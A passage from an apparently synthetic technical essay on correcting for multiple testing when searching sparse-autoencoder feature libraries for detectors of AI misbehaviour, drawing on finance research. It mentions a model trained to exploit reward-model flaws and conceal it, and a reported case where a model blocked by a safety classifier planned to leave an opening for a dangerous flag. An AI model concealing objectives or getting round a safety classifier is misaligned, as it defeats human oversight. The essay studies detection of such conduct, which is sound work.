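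The Sharpe ratio therefore affects the discount only through the t-statistic. Harvey and Liu also discount a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.78, which buys low-risk stocks with borrowed money and bets against high-risk ones. With 50 trials, its ratio falls by only 7.9%. The ratio of 0.75 fell by nearly 60% with 200 trials, and the difference in the number of trials explains only part of the gap. The 7.9% discount implies a t-statistic of about 7, and so a record of about 80 years, compared with 20 for the other strategy.

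### The same haircut for a detector

Harvey and Liu write that their method extends to any performance measure with a probabilistic interpretation. They don't mention AUROC, but it qualifies because the Mann–Whitney formula turns an AUROC into a p-value. With 100 positive and 100 negative examples, a useless feature's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.041.

Suppose the best of 32,768 features has an AUROC of 0.72. That is 5.4 standard deviations above 0.5, and a single useless feature would score that high about 4 times in 100 million. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this probability by 32,768, giving an adjusted p-value of 0.0013. A feature tested alone would have that p-value if it scored 3.0 standard deviations above 0.5, so the discounted AUROC is about 0.62. If the best feature had instead scored 0.68, the adjusted p-value would be 0.18 and the discounted AUROC about 0.54.

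| Reported AUROC | After the haircut | Share of the margin over 0.5 lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.54 | 79% |
| 0.72 | 0.62 | 44% |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 21% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 11% |

The bottom rows use the far tail of the normal curve, where it is only approximate. The discount reduces any score up to 0.67 to 0.5, and the threshold for passing at the 5% level is 0.69.

Adding transcripts shrinks the discount a great deal. With 400 examples of each kind, an AUROC of 0.68 would fall only to 0.65. Shrinking the library helps less. With 100 examples of each kind and only 1,000 features, 0.68 would fall to 0.60, and the team would have had to choose those features without looking at the labels. All these figures assume independent transcripts. A team with many runs of a few scenarios should use the effective sample size, which will make its discounts much larger.

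The haircut score is the score that would be equally surprising if the team had tested only one feature. It doesn't forecast how the detector will do on new transcripts, and it can be higher or lower than the true value. For example, the best of the 100 features that all have a true AUROC of 0.80 scores about 0.88. In a library of 32,768, the haircut lowers this to 0.83, which is still too high. If the library instead holds one real feature, with a true AUROC of 0.72, and 32,767 useless ones, the real feature will usually come top with a score near 0.72. The haircut lowers this to 0.62, which is far too low. A forecast would have to account for how many good features the library holds and how good they are, which the Bonferroni correction doesn't do.

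### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, start from the best score that worthless strategies would produce by chance and ask how far the winner exceeds it. Their measure corrects for the number of trials and for returns that do not follow the normal curve. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a tutorial with code, sets out the calculation. The benchmark is

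SR₀ = (standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all trials) × (expected maximum of N standard normal draws)

and the deflated Sharpe ratio is the probability

Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1) × SR² / 4) )

Here Φ is the normal cumulative probability, SR the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, T the number of periods, s the skewness of the returns and k their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal curve and higher for fat tails. A strategy that earns small steady gains and occasionally suffers a huge loss has negative skewness and high kurtosis, which both enlarge the denominator and lower the result. Harvey and Liu's haircut doesn't adjust for either, which they list as a limitation.

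Assuming normal returns and 200 worthless independent trials, the strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 has a yearly benchmark of 0.62 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.72. The deflated ratio is well short of the 0.95 that corresponds to the usual 5% level.

The detector version needs only the benchmark from the previous section, an AUROC of 0.67 for the best of 32,768 useless features. A winner at 0.72 is 1.2 standard deviations above it, which gives a probability of about 0.89. A winner at 0.68 gets about 0.60. The winner at 0.72 passed Bonferroni comfortably, with an adjusted p-value of 0.0013. The two methods differ because Bonferroni tests whether the winner is better than useless, while the deflated score tests whether its true AUROC is above 0.67, a tougher requirement. Bonferroni is the right test for a team that only wants to know whether it has found anything at all.

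One practical advantage of the deflated ratio is that it uses the spread of scores across the trials actually run. But in a feature library, some of that spread comes from features that really track misbehaviour. These features raise the benchmark and make the test too strict.

### Shuffling the labels

Features overlap, so all these formulas overcount the trials. A team can avoid counting trials by running its own search on data with no real signal and measuring the scores it finds.

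White (2000) applied this idea to finance in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, trying to predict the daily direction of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 29 technical indicators such as recent momentum. Using three indicators at a time gives 3,654 models. The best model got the direction right on 54.7% of days, against 50.8% for a simple benchmark, and its p-value was 0.0036 without correcting for the search.

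White then resampled the days 500 times, in blocks so that neighbouring days stayed together. In each resample, White took every model's gain over the benchmark, subtracted its gain on the real data so that no model had an edge on average, and recorded the largest result. The real winner's gain was unremarkable among these 500 maxima, with a p-value of 0.204. A Bonferroni correction would have multiplied the unadjusted p-value of 0.0036 by 3,654, giving the maximum of 1. Testing the 3,654 models raised the p-value only as much as about 63 independent trials would have. This equivalent number of trials depends on how the models are scored. When White scored the same models by squared error, the p-value rose from 0.107 to 0.367, which corresponds to about four independent trials.

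White had to resample because a market has one history and its order matters. A safety team has labels, and it can shuffle them:

1. Write down the whole search, including the features, layers, pooling rules and any filtering of transcripts.
2. Run it on the true labels and record the best score.
3. Shuffle the labels between scenarios, so that all transcripts from one scenario keep a common label.
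4. Rerun the whole search on the shuffled labels and record the best score, whichever feature achieves it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say 1,000.
6. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffles whose best score is at least the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

The formula in step 6 appears in *Excess Separability* (2026), which tests whether a model saw a benchmark during training. Adding 1 to both counts prevents a p-value of zero, which was the fault in the permutation test for reward-hacking features. Statisticians call this procedure a max-statistic test. It needs no assumption about overlap, ties or the shape of the tails, because these are the same in the shuffled data as in the real data.

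Step 3 matters most when there are few scenarios. In the earlier example of ten bad and ten harmless scenarios, chance produced about four perfect detectors. If the team shuffles labels by scenario, about 99% of shuffles will also produce at least one perfect detector, so a perfect score gets a p-value near 0.99. Shuffling the labels of single transcripts instead would make the same score look highly significant. With only three scenarios of each kind, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, so no p-value can be below 0.05.

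When a data set has both bad and harmless transcripts within each scenario, or contains contrastive pairs, the team should shuffle labels within each scenario or pair. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) swaps the two labels within matched pairs, and declares a target untestable if it has fewer than eight distinct pairs for either selection or evaluation. Eight pairs allow 256 arrangements of the labels.

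Rescoring only the feature that won on the true labels at step 4 saves time but leaves the search out of the comparison. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) measured the difference using repeated measurements from the same people. Repeating the selection in every shuffle raised the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores from 0.676 to 0.715. Both versions gave a p-value of 0.042, but that is 1/24, the lowest value possible with the 23 shuffles used. The gap between the percentiles would probably be much wider in a search over thousands of features.

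The full rerun takes little compute for single features, because an AUROC depends only on how the transcripts rank, and shuffling the labels doesn't change the ranks. The team ranks the transcripts once for each feature and then, for each shuffle, adds up the ranks of those labelled bad. For 32,768 features, 200 transcripts and 1,000 shuffles, that is at most about 6.6 billion additions, which a laptop can do in seconds. White notes that a team searching in stages can store the random seed and the best score so far in each resample, then add new candidates later without rerunning the old ones. The same works for shuffles.

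In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) ran a max-statistic test on a library of about 32,000 features for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They asked the model 20 introspective questions and 20 practical ones, 100 times each, and looked for features that were more active in answers using a philosophical vocabulary. In each of 200 shuffles, they recorded the largest difference in mean activation for any feature.

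The shuffles moved answers individually, though the 100 answers to each question have a lot in common. If the answers to each question were identical, shuffling whole questions instead would make the differences expected by chance about ten times as large, so a feature that narrowly beats the single-answer shuffles could still have done so by chance. The comparison also sets introspective questions against questions about recipes and car repair, so a feature could pass by tracking the subject of the question.

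### Decoy features

A max-statistic test assesses the best feature. To assess a longer list, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, by Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar, uses knockoffs. A knockoff is a synthetic decoy for one feature, built to have the same correlations with the other features but generated without the labels. If a feature predicts the label no better than its decoy, there is no reason to trust it.

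Enkhbayar used a library of 32,768 features from one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell positive from negative in 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, made a decoy for each, and fitted one logistic regression to all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. Each feature's statistic W is the size of its weight minus the size of its decoy's weight.

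For a useless feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have W above t. The method picks the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

where 0.1 is the target false discovery rate. The threshold came out at 0.158 and selected 129 features. At most 11 features can have had W at or below −0.158, since a twelfth would have broken the limit. The 10% is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 10% of these particular 129 are false.

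The idea suits feature libraries well because it handles overlap directly, but this application has serious weaknesses. The guarantee requires decoys that are statistically interchangeable with the real features. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, but SAE features are never negative and most are zero most of the time. One of the top ten features selected here was active on 5% of sentences, while its decoy takes positive and negative values on every sentence. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. A simple check would be to shuffle the sentiment labels and count how many features the procedure still selects, but Enkhbayar does not report one.

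The accuracy figure also does little to show that the features track sentiment, though some of them surely do, since film reviews contain it. Enkhbayar reports 77.4% and takes it as proof of real signal because guessing would give 50%, but this is accuracy on the sentences used for fitting. An unpenalised linear fit of 1,024 random columns to 4,096 coin tosses would get about 72% of them right, and one with 129 random columns about 57%. The penalty would lower both. Enkhbayar attributes the 77.4% to the selected features in one place and to all the features plus their decoys in another, so it is unclear which comparison applies.

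Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the 512 features are noise, which the method can't establish. It limits false selections but not missed ones, and it tests only whether a feature adds anything to all the others. If two features both track praise, the regression may give the weight to one and drop the other, though either would make a good detector. Of the 383 features not selected, 203 had a positive W, close to the half expected if most of them added nothing. This gives Enkhbayar's conclusion some support, but a feature that adds nothing to the other 511 may still be informative on its own.

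Knockoffs would be harder to use on misbehaviour. Enkhbayar's version needs more examples than features, so a team with 200 transcripts could test fewer than 200 features from its library. Choosing the features by how active they are adds no snooping, because it doesn't use the labels. But it discards rare features, and a feature for sabotage or deception is likely to be rare.

Guo and colleagues object instead that controlling selection errors does not test what happens when someone intervenes on a feature. In one example, which they picked after the fact, switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability that a model would complete a sentence about Turkey with "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. This criticism matters for anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour through its features, but it has less force for detectors,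 which only have to go off at the right times.

### Forty-three features for concealment

An independent researcher applied Bonferroni's correction to a search for deception features in a version of Llama 3.3 70B. Other researchers had trained the model to exploit flaws in a reward model and to hide that it was doing so. For each of 3,573 prompts, the independent researcher averaged the activations over a response that concealed this objective and over one that confessed it. The researcher then compared the two kinds of response on all 65,536 features in a library, and 43 features passed the corrected test.

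The search corrected for the size of the library by using a p-value threshold of 0.05 / 65,536, or 7.6 in 10 million. This may have been too strict. Chance should put about 65 of 65,536 useless features below 0.001, but only 11 more features had p-values between the threshold and 0.001. Most features probably did not activate on these responses, which would make the real number of candidates much smaller.

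One of the five features listed as passing has a p-value of 4.5 in a million, which is too high to pass. The write-up describes paired tests, but the published code runs unpaired ones. The researcher also tried averaging over the whole conversation, found that the effect vanished, and reported the response-only version as the main result. Counting both versions doubles the number of trials and halves the threshold, so another of the five narrowly fails. The strongest feature, with a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰, still passes unless many of the 3,573 prompts are near copies of each other.

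Yet even that feature would make a poor detector. With thousands of examples, a tiny difference in averages can produce a tiny p-value. If the activations were roughly normal, a p-value of 5 × 10⁻³⁰ from 3,573 responses of each kind would correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.58.

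## How many discoveries are false: the dispute in finance

Corrections for multiple testing limit the risk of false findings, but they don't estimate how many published findings are false. Finance researchers have argued about that number for more than a decade. Their estimates of the share of published stock-return factors that are false range from under 2% to more than half, although they use largely the same market data. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of "false". The rest depends on how many of the candidate factors had a real effect. That is hard to establish from published factors, but a safety team can partly measure the equivalent in a feature library.

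### The evidence for widespread failure

Harvey and colleagues wrote that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false". The 2016 version of their paper supports this with a count. Of 296 published factors that had passed the old threshold, 158 failed Bonferroni's correction, 142 failed Holm's, and 132 failed BHY at a 1% false discovery rate. At a 5% rate, 80 failed BHY. Only the Bonferroni count, 53% of the factors, is a majority.

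Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020), in *Replicating Anomalies*, rebuilt 452 anomalies using the same rules for each. They reduced the influence of microcaps, the smallest companies, which make up about 61% of American stocks but only 3% of their total value. An anomaly that exists only among microcaps is hard to trade on. Under these rules, 65% of the anomalies fell short of a t-statistic of 1.96, and 82% fell short of 2.78, the hurdle BHY gave for the 316 factors at a 5% false discovery rate. Anomalies based on trading frictions, such as the cost of buying and selling a stock, did worst, with 96% failing the lower hurdle. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026), a paper on how to select trading strategies, cites these failure rates as evidence that failure is the usual outcome in the field.

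Both studies start from factors that researchers chose to write about. Chordia, Goyal and Saretto (2020), in *Anomalies and False Rejections*, instead generated over two million strategies by computer. A preliminary draft, *Anomalies and Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2018), explains how they did it. They took 156 company variables, mostly from financial accounts, and formed every level, yearly growth rate, ratio of two levels and ratio of two growth rates, plus every difference of two variables divided by a third. Each of the resulting 2,385,778 strategies bought the top tenth of stocks on its measure and sold short the bottom tenth.

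The published paper combines these strategies with information about strategies that were published to infer what researchers could have studied. It puts the t-statistic threshold at 3.8 or 3.4, depending on the type of test. It estimates that about 45% of findings would be false if researchers ignored the number of tests.

### The evidence that most findings hold up

Chen and Zimmermann (2020), in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, checked the 452 anomalies against the original papers. They found only 240 distinct characteristics, because the other 212 anomalies were the same strategies with a different rebalancing frequency. Only 118 of the 240 had clearly produced a significant return in the original papers. One of the others was the ratio of research spending to sales, which the original paper had reported as having little or no relation to returns. When Chen and Zimmermann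 repeated the 118 with methods close to the originals, 117 had t-statistics above 1.96 and the other had 1.93.

This is a strong objection to the word "replicating", since a test can't fail to replicate a result that nobody reported. But it has little bearing on data snooping. Repeating an analysis on the same data will reproduce a result that arose by chance, so the 117 successes show mainly that the original researchers calculated correctly.

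The evidence on how much of the reported returns is luck comes from the sizes of the t-statistics. Chen and Zimmermann (2018), in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, studied 156 portfolios from 115 publications and estimated that publication bias accounts for 12% of the typical return, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. At that rate, a factor that earned 8% a year in the original sample would have a true return of about 7%. They estimated that 1.5% of these published predictors are false discoveries.

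If every factor were worthless and journals published only those with t-statistics above 2.0, about 6% of the published t-statistics would exceed 3.0. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2022) reviews data in which 183 of 207 predictors had t-statistics above 2.0. Of those 183, 121 (66%) exceeded 3.0 and 26 exceeded 6.0, a level that no feasible amount of searching would produce by luck.

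Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, traced how the success rate changes from one set of choices to another. They started from Hou and colleagues' study, in which 35% of anomalies passed, and ended with 153 factors in 93 countries.

| Choice | Share of factors that are significant |
|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' result | 35% |
| Longer sample, 15 more factors, different construction | 55.6% |
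| Drop factors that the original papers did not find significant | 61.3% |
| Subtract the return due to market exposure | 82.4% |
| Apply BHY | 75.6% |
| Use a joint Bayesian model instead of BHY | 82.4% |
| Extend the Bayesian model to 93 countries | 82.4% |

The two largest jumps in the success rate, of about 21 percentage points each, have nothing to do with the number of tests. One comes from the choice of how to build a factor and over what period. The other comes from measuring alpha, the return left after subtracting what a factor's exposure to the whole market would earn. Jensen and colleagues defend using alpha on theoretical grounds. For example, the theory behind buying low-risk stocks predicts a positive alpha but a raw return near zero or below, so a test of raw returns would count a correct prediction as a failure. The argument is reasonable, but the success rate still depends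 heavily on decisions that no correction for multiple testing covers, while the BHY correction moves it by only 7 points.

Their best evidence against strict corrections comes from later data. Each year they took the factors that their Bayesian model accepted but BHY rejected, and tracked their returns only after the original papers' samples had ended. In the United States, from 1990 to 2020, the average of these factors had a yearly alpha of 0.93 times its residual volatility, with a t-statistic above 5. Investors who had applied BHY would have missed this alpha. The paper discloses that Kelly and Pedersen both work for AQR Capital Management, an investment firm.

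### Insignificant and false

Harvey and colleagues counted 158 insignificant factors, which are factors whose t-statistics miss a hurdle. These factors are not necessarily false, because a factor is false only if its true return is zero. Chen and Zimmermann simulated the statistical model in Harvey and colleagues' paper and found that only 8.8% of factors with t-statistics above 1.96 were false. A hurdle of 2.3 would have been enough for a 5% false discovery rate. Harvey and colleagues preferred a 1% rate, which requires a hurdle of about 3.0, but 81% of the factors between 1.96 and 3.0 in their model are real.

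The 2018 draft by Chordia and colleagues shows how much this confusion can change an estimate. About 30% of its strategies had alphas with t-statistics beyond 1.96, and 2.7% passed the stricter threshold of 3.79. The draft counted strategies that passed only the first threshold as probably lucky, which makes 91% of the 30% lucky. But if all two million strategies had been worthless, about 5% should have passed at 1.96, so luck would ordinarily explain no more than a sixth of the 30%. Correlation between strategies can push the share that pass by luck above 5% in a single market history, but hardly to 27%. The published paper replaces the 91% with 45%.

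The two sides also studied different populations. Harvey and colleagues included broad economic factors such as consumption growth, while Chen and Zimmermann looked only at company characteristics that predict returns across stocks. In 2018 Chen and Zimmermann said they could not fully reconcile the two sets of results. They said their 12% figure applies only to predictors that can survive journal review, not to uncontrolled data mining.

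Findings about what predicts the return of the whole stock market seem much less reliable than findings about individual stocks. In their review, Chen and Zimmermann considered 21 variables that original papers had reported as predicting the market's return. Only 10 had an effect in the same direction when other researchers repeated the tests, and none was significant at the 1% level. Anyone who applies a false discovery rate from research on individual stocks to a new setting therefore has to explain why that setting is more like individual stocks than the whole market.

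### Calculating the share of false findings

The share of false findings follows from three quantities. Let π be the share of candidates with a real effect, α the p-value cutoff, and w the power, which is the chance that a candidate with a real effect passes the cutoff. Then

false share = (1 − π)α / ((1 − π)α + πw)

The numerator is the share of all candidates that are useless and pass by luck. The denominator adds the real ones that pass.

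Suppose 50 of 32,768 features track misbehaviour, the cutoff is 0.001 and the test has 80% power. About 33 useless features (32,718 × 0.001) will pass by chance, along with 40 real ones (50 × 0.8), so about 45% of the findings are false. At a cutoff of 0.05, about 1,636 useless features pass, and even if all 50 real ones do too, 97% of the findings are false. A p-value of 0.05 does not mean a 5% chance that the finding is false, and in a large library the chance can be much higher.

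The next table keeps the real features equally strong and varies only how many there are.

| Real features among 32,768 | False share, cutoff 0.05 | False share, cutoff 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97% | 45% |
| 500 | 77% | 7% |
| 5,000 | 22% | 0.7% |
| 16,384 | 5% | 0.1% |

The bottom row resembles an example in Chen (2018), *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?*, which argues that testing many candidates need not call for a stricter hurdle. In the example, 1,000 factors are true and 1,000 are false. Of these 2,000 factors, 1,000 have t-statistics above 1.96, and 50 of those are false, so the false share is 5% with the old hurdle of 1.96. The paper, later published in *Management Science* (2025), proves that, in general, keeping the false share at 5% requires a hurdle above 1.96 only if false candidates outnumber the candidates that pass 1.96. With 50 real features in 32,768, 99.8%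 of candidates are false and about 5% pass, so the hurdle must rise a long way.

For published factors, the rule is hard to apply because the data leave out the factors that failed. Chen refitted a model to resampled data on published predictors and found that the share of false factors among all those tried could be anywhere from 0% to 70%. The t-statistic hurdle needed for a 5% false share ranged from 0 to 3.0, so this evidence doesn't rule out either Harvey and colleagues' hurdle of 3.0 or one below 2.0. The false share among *published* predictors is easier to estimate because it depends mostly on the large t-statistics that journals publish. Chen estimates with 95% confidence that this share is at most 22%.

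A stricter cutoff also loses real features. In the example with 50 real features, Bonferroni's cutoff would let through almost no useless features but only about 11 real ones. Weak tests miss more real features and also raise the share of findings that are false. At a cutoff of 0.001, a fall in power from 80% to 20% reduces the real findings from 40 to 10, while the false ones stay at 33. *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics* (2020) cites a survey in which 90% of results in many areas of economics came from tests with too little power. Low power also exaggerates the effects that do pass.

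### Shrinkage

The share of findings that are false describes a whole list, but a team that has picked one feature wants to know how much of that feature's score to believe. Chen and Zimmermann's 12% is an answer to this second kind of question. It comes from shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the average by an amount that depends on how spread out all the estimates are.

Write a candidate's t-statistic as t = θ + Z. Here θ is its true effect in units of standard errors, and Z is noise with a variance of 1. Suppose that true effects across candidates follow a normal curve with mean zero and variance σ², and that they are independent of the noise. The variance of t across candidates is then σ² + 1, and the expected true effect of a candidate with a given t is

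E(θ | t) = t × σ² / (σ² + 1) = t × (1 − 1/Var(t))

The fraction of the score to remove is 1/Var(t), the share of the t-statistics' variance that is due to noise. If their variance is 9, the expected bias is 1/9 of the score, or about 11%. If their variance is 1, as it would be for pure noise, the correction removes the whole score.

The shrinkage formula does not include the number of candidates, so a t-statistic of 5 shrinks by the same fraction whether it was the best of ten or of a million, as long as the selection depended only on t. Harvey and Liu's haircut grows with the number of trials because it assumes every other candidate is useless, whereas shrinkage uses the other candidates as evidence about how large real effects tend to be.

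Chen and Zimmermann could not compute the variance of the t-statistics directly, because papers with small t-statistics are rarely published, so they inferred it from the shape of the published part of the distribution. A normal curve with a variance of 10 implies that 65% of the t-statistics above 2.0 also exceed 3.0, which nearly matches the 66% in the data, and it gives a shrinkage of 10%. They report that models from three independent teams, including Harvey and colleagues, imply shrinkage between 10% and 15%.

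The result can reverse in a different population. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, took about 200 of the same kind of anomalies but used only returns after 2005 and roughly the 3,000 largest stocks. The variance of the t-statistics was 1.09, so the formula removes 92% of every return, which cuts the best anomaly from 0.66% a month to 0.06%. This is slightly too much, because the typical anomaly still earned 0.07% a month, and shrinking towards that figure instead of zero would leave about 0.12%. Chen and Welch think the original findings were real and that trading by investors has since removed most of the returns. For a detector, the variance therefore has to come from the same library, behaviour and kind of transcripts as the score.

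### When most features are useless

The simple formula also assumes that true effects follow a normal curve, with many middling values. But a feature library may contain tens of thousands of features that are unrelated to the behaviour and a handful that track it well.

The formula fails in the example with 50 real features. With 100 examples of each kind, 80% power at a cutoff of 0.001 corresponds to a true AUROC of about 0.66, or 3.9 standard deviations above 0.5. The 50 features raise the variance of all 32,768 scores only from 1 to about 1.02, so the formula would remove 98% of every feature's margin over 0.5, including the real features' margins.

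Bayes' rule with the correct mixture gives very different answers depending on how far a feature is above 0.5, so no single percentage reduction fits every feature. A feature 3 standard deviations above 0.5 has only an 8% chance of being real, and its margin should shrink by about 89%. At 4 standard deviations, the chance is 82% and the margin should shrink by about a fifth. At 5, the feature is almost certainly real, but its margin should still shrink by about a fifth because of the winner's curse.

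The feature at 4 standard deviations, with an AUROC of about 0.66, also illustrates the dispute in finance. Its Bonferroni-adjusted p-value is 1, since about one useless feature in the library should score that high by luck, and the haircut would reduce its AUROC to 0.5. But about 24 of the 50 real features should score at least as high, so the feature is probably real. It would make sense to keep it if we knew about those 50, but to discard it if we feared there were none.

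### Estimating the share in a feature library

A safety team can't use published factors to estimate how many of its features are real. Finance researchers propose factors for a reason, and referees and editors then discard many of the weak ones. SAE features go through no such filter for relevance to misbehaviour. Machine-made trading strategies are a closer comparison, but the share that passes a t-statistic of 2.0 is still far above the 5% expected by luck. Chen and Zimmermann report that 30% pass in one set of 18,113 strategies, and 10% to 20% pass in the set from Chordia and colleagues. Those strategies combine accounting variables that investors already watch, and there is no evidence that a similar share of a general feature library would track deception.

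The team has one advantage over finance researchers because it can see its failures. Chen notes that a complete, machine-made set of factors avoids the problem of missing results, and a feature library is complete in this sense. In the example, about 33 useless features should fall below a p-value of 0.001 by luck. If the team counts 73 features below that threshold, it can estimate the false share as 33/73, or 45%, without knowing how many real features exist or how strong they are. If the features are independent, the number that pass by luck would typically vary by about 6 either way, so an excess of 40 would be hard to attribute to luck.

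The same method is too imprecise to detect weak features. A common way to estimate the number of useless candidates is to count those with p-values above 0.5 and double the count, since useless candidates are equally likely to fall above or below 0.5. For 32,768 independent features, that estimate has a standard error of about 180, so it can't distinguish 50 real features from none. The team can learn that its library contains some strong features, but not whether it also contains a hundred weak ones.

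Both calculations need a sensible count of candidates. In the search for concealment features, fewer features had p-values below 0.001 than would be expected by chance in the full library, probably because most features never activated. Using the full library as the count would therefore imply that every finding was false, including the one with a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰.

Correlation between features is a further difficulty. The stock predictors that Chen and Zimmermann studied are only weakly correlated, and it takes 60 separate components to account for 90% of the variance in their returns. Features in a library may be far more correlated, especially on transcripts from a few scenarios. The number that pass by luck could then be near zero on most data sets and in the hundreds on a few, even if it averages 33. Shuffling the labels by scenario and recounting each time would show the team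 how widely this number varies.

The share of discoveries that are false will also differ between behaviours. Using decoys, Enkhbayar selected 129 of 512 features for the sentiment of film reviews. Even allowing for the weaknesses of that test, sentiment probably leaves traces in many features, while sabotage might leave them in only three. Features that track only the subject of the bad transcripts also count as true discoveries in the statistical sense.

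## What a high score and a plausible label do not show

If a feature still scores well after every correction for the number of trials, including a shuffle of the labels by scenario, the team can conclude that the feature is associated with the labels on transcripts like those it searched. A team that calls it a "deception feature" usually also implies that the model learned something about deception, that the feature tracks deception rather than an accident of how the team collected its transcripts, and sometimes that the feature helps produce the deception. The score can be equally high whether these claims are true or false, and correcting it more heavily for the number of trials does not test them.

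| Claim | What else could produce the score | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is associated with the labels | Luck in the search | Haircuts, shuffled labels, new transcripts |
| The association comes from what the model learned | Words in the text that even an untrained network passes along | The same search on a randomised network |
| The feature tracks the behaviour | Another difference between the bad and harmless transcripts | Transcripts in which that difference and the behaviour come apart |
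| The feature helps to cause the behaviour | A by-product of the behaviour, or a reaction to it | Changing the feature and observing the model |

### Good scores from a random network

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations, because the analysis did not correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, an early language model, with all its weights set at random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this network, averaged the activations over each sentence, and split each layer's activity into principal components, the directions along which it varies most. Some components correlated with whether the review was positive, at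 p < 0.05. The researchers deliberately made no correction for the number of tests and do not expect these correlations to survive one, so this part of the result is ordinary data snooping.

A correction does not remove the other part. A probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen. Even a random network gives each word a consistent vector, so the average over a sentence retains some information about its words. A probe can learn that the vector for "excellent" goes with praise. That association is real, but it comes from the reviews, and the network only preserves it.

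The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to run the whole analysis on many randomised copies of the network and see how often a copy scores at least as well as the trained one. The p-value has the same formula as for shuffled labels, with random networks in place of shuffles, so 20 copies are just enough for a p-value below 0.05. The researchers used 100 copies and tried three tasks:

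- On 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The later layers did pull further ahead of them.
- On labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks.
- On predicting the latitude and longitude of places from their names, the researchers used a small model called Pythia-160m and left its initial word vectors intact. Those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers on top reduced this to about 38%, while the trained network's last layers were clearly ahead of the random ones.

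In the first result, the words alone could explain the probe's accuracy, so that accuracy is no evidence that BERT represents sentiment, although it may still do so. The researchers give a similar warning about the word-labelling task, where much of the information is already in the word vectors.

A feature that responds to the word "bypass" might score well as a misbehaviour detector because models that break rules often write about bypassing something. It would work, but a text search for the word would do the same job with less computation, and both would fail once the model stopped using the word. The feature would therefore not serve the main purpose of looking inside a model, which is to detect misbehaviour that doesn't show in its text.

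In one case described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model then planned to leave an opening in the script where the user could add the flag later. Features for evasion and secrecy activated while it wrote this plan, although the text did not mention concealment or evasion. A network that represented only the words in its input would be unlikely to produce these activations.

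### Readable features without learning

A readable label does not necessarily show that a feature reflects more than the input text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models, then sampled 100 features from each SAE and used Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B to label them. Llama was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the right tokens were marked. The AUROC for this task measures how well a label fits its feature, not whether the feature detects misbehaviour.

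In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which the trained network received fresh random noise for each token, so the same word never had the same vector twice. Scores fell almost to chance. Consistent word vectors therefore seem to be enough to produce readable features, even without learning in the layers above them. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, so the metric has some use there.

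The features themselves were different in kind. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token t, and then the entropy

−Σ pₜ log pₜ

which is zero for a feature that is only ever active on one token and grows as the activation spreads over more of them. In trained networks the entropy rose in later layers. In random networks it stayed low, because most features responded to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing meaningful in trained networks, only that good average label scores can't establish that they do.

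A safety team can apply the entropy measure to its top-scoring feature in minutes. If nearly all of the feature's activation in the bad transcripts falls on a single word, the feature is a keyword detector.

The full comparison with random networks takes more compute for a feature library than for a probe, because the team would have to train a new SAE on every random network before repeating the search. Heap and colleagues used 100 million tokens for each SAE, so training 20 of them would be feasible for a small model but would take a lot of compute for a leading one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a control that needs less compute, randomly rotating the activations. This keeps everything the model learned but breaks the match between the activations and the SAE's directions. Rerunning the search on rotated activations would show whether the team's features separate the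 transcripts any better than arbitrary directions do. A feature could pass that test and still respond only to a word, so the rotation does not replace the random network. Neither paper applies its controls to a search for misbehaviour features.

### When two labels agree on every example

A feature can reflect something the model really learned but not the misbehaviour it is meant to detect. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolated this problem in a small game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then a user who claims to be either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. In the main version, two letters chosen at random for each prompt stand for 0 and 1, so a probe can't succeed just by reading which letter the model is about to write.

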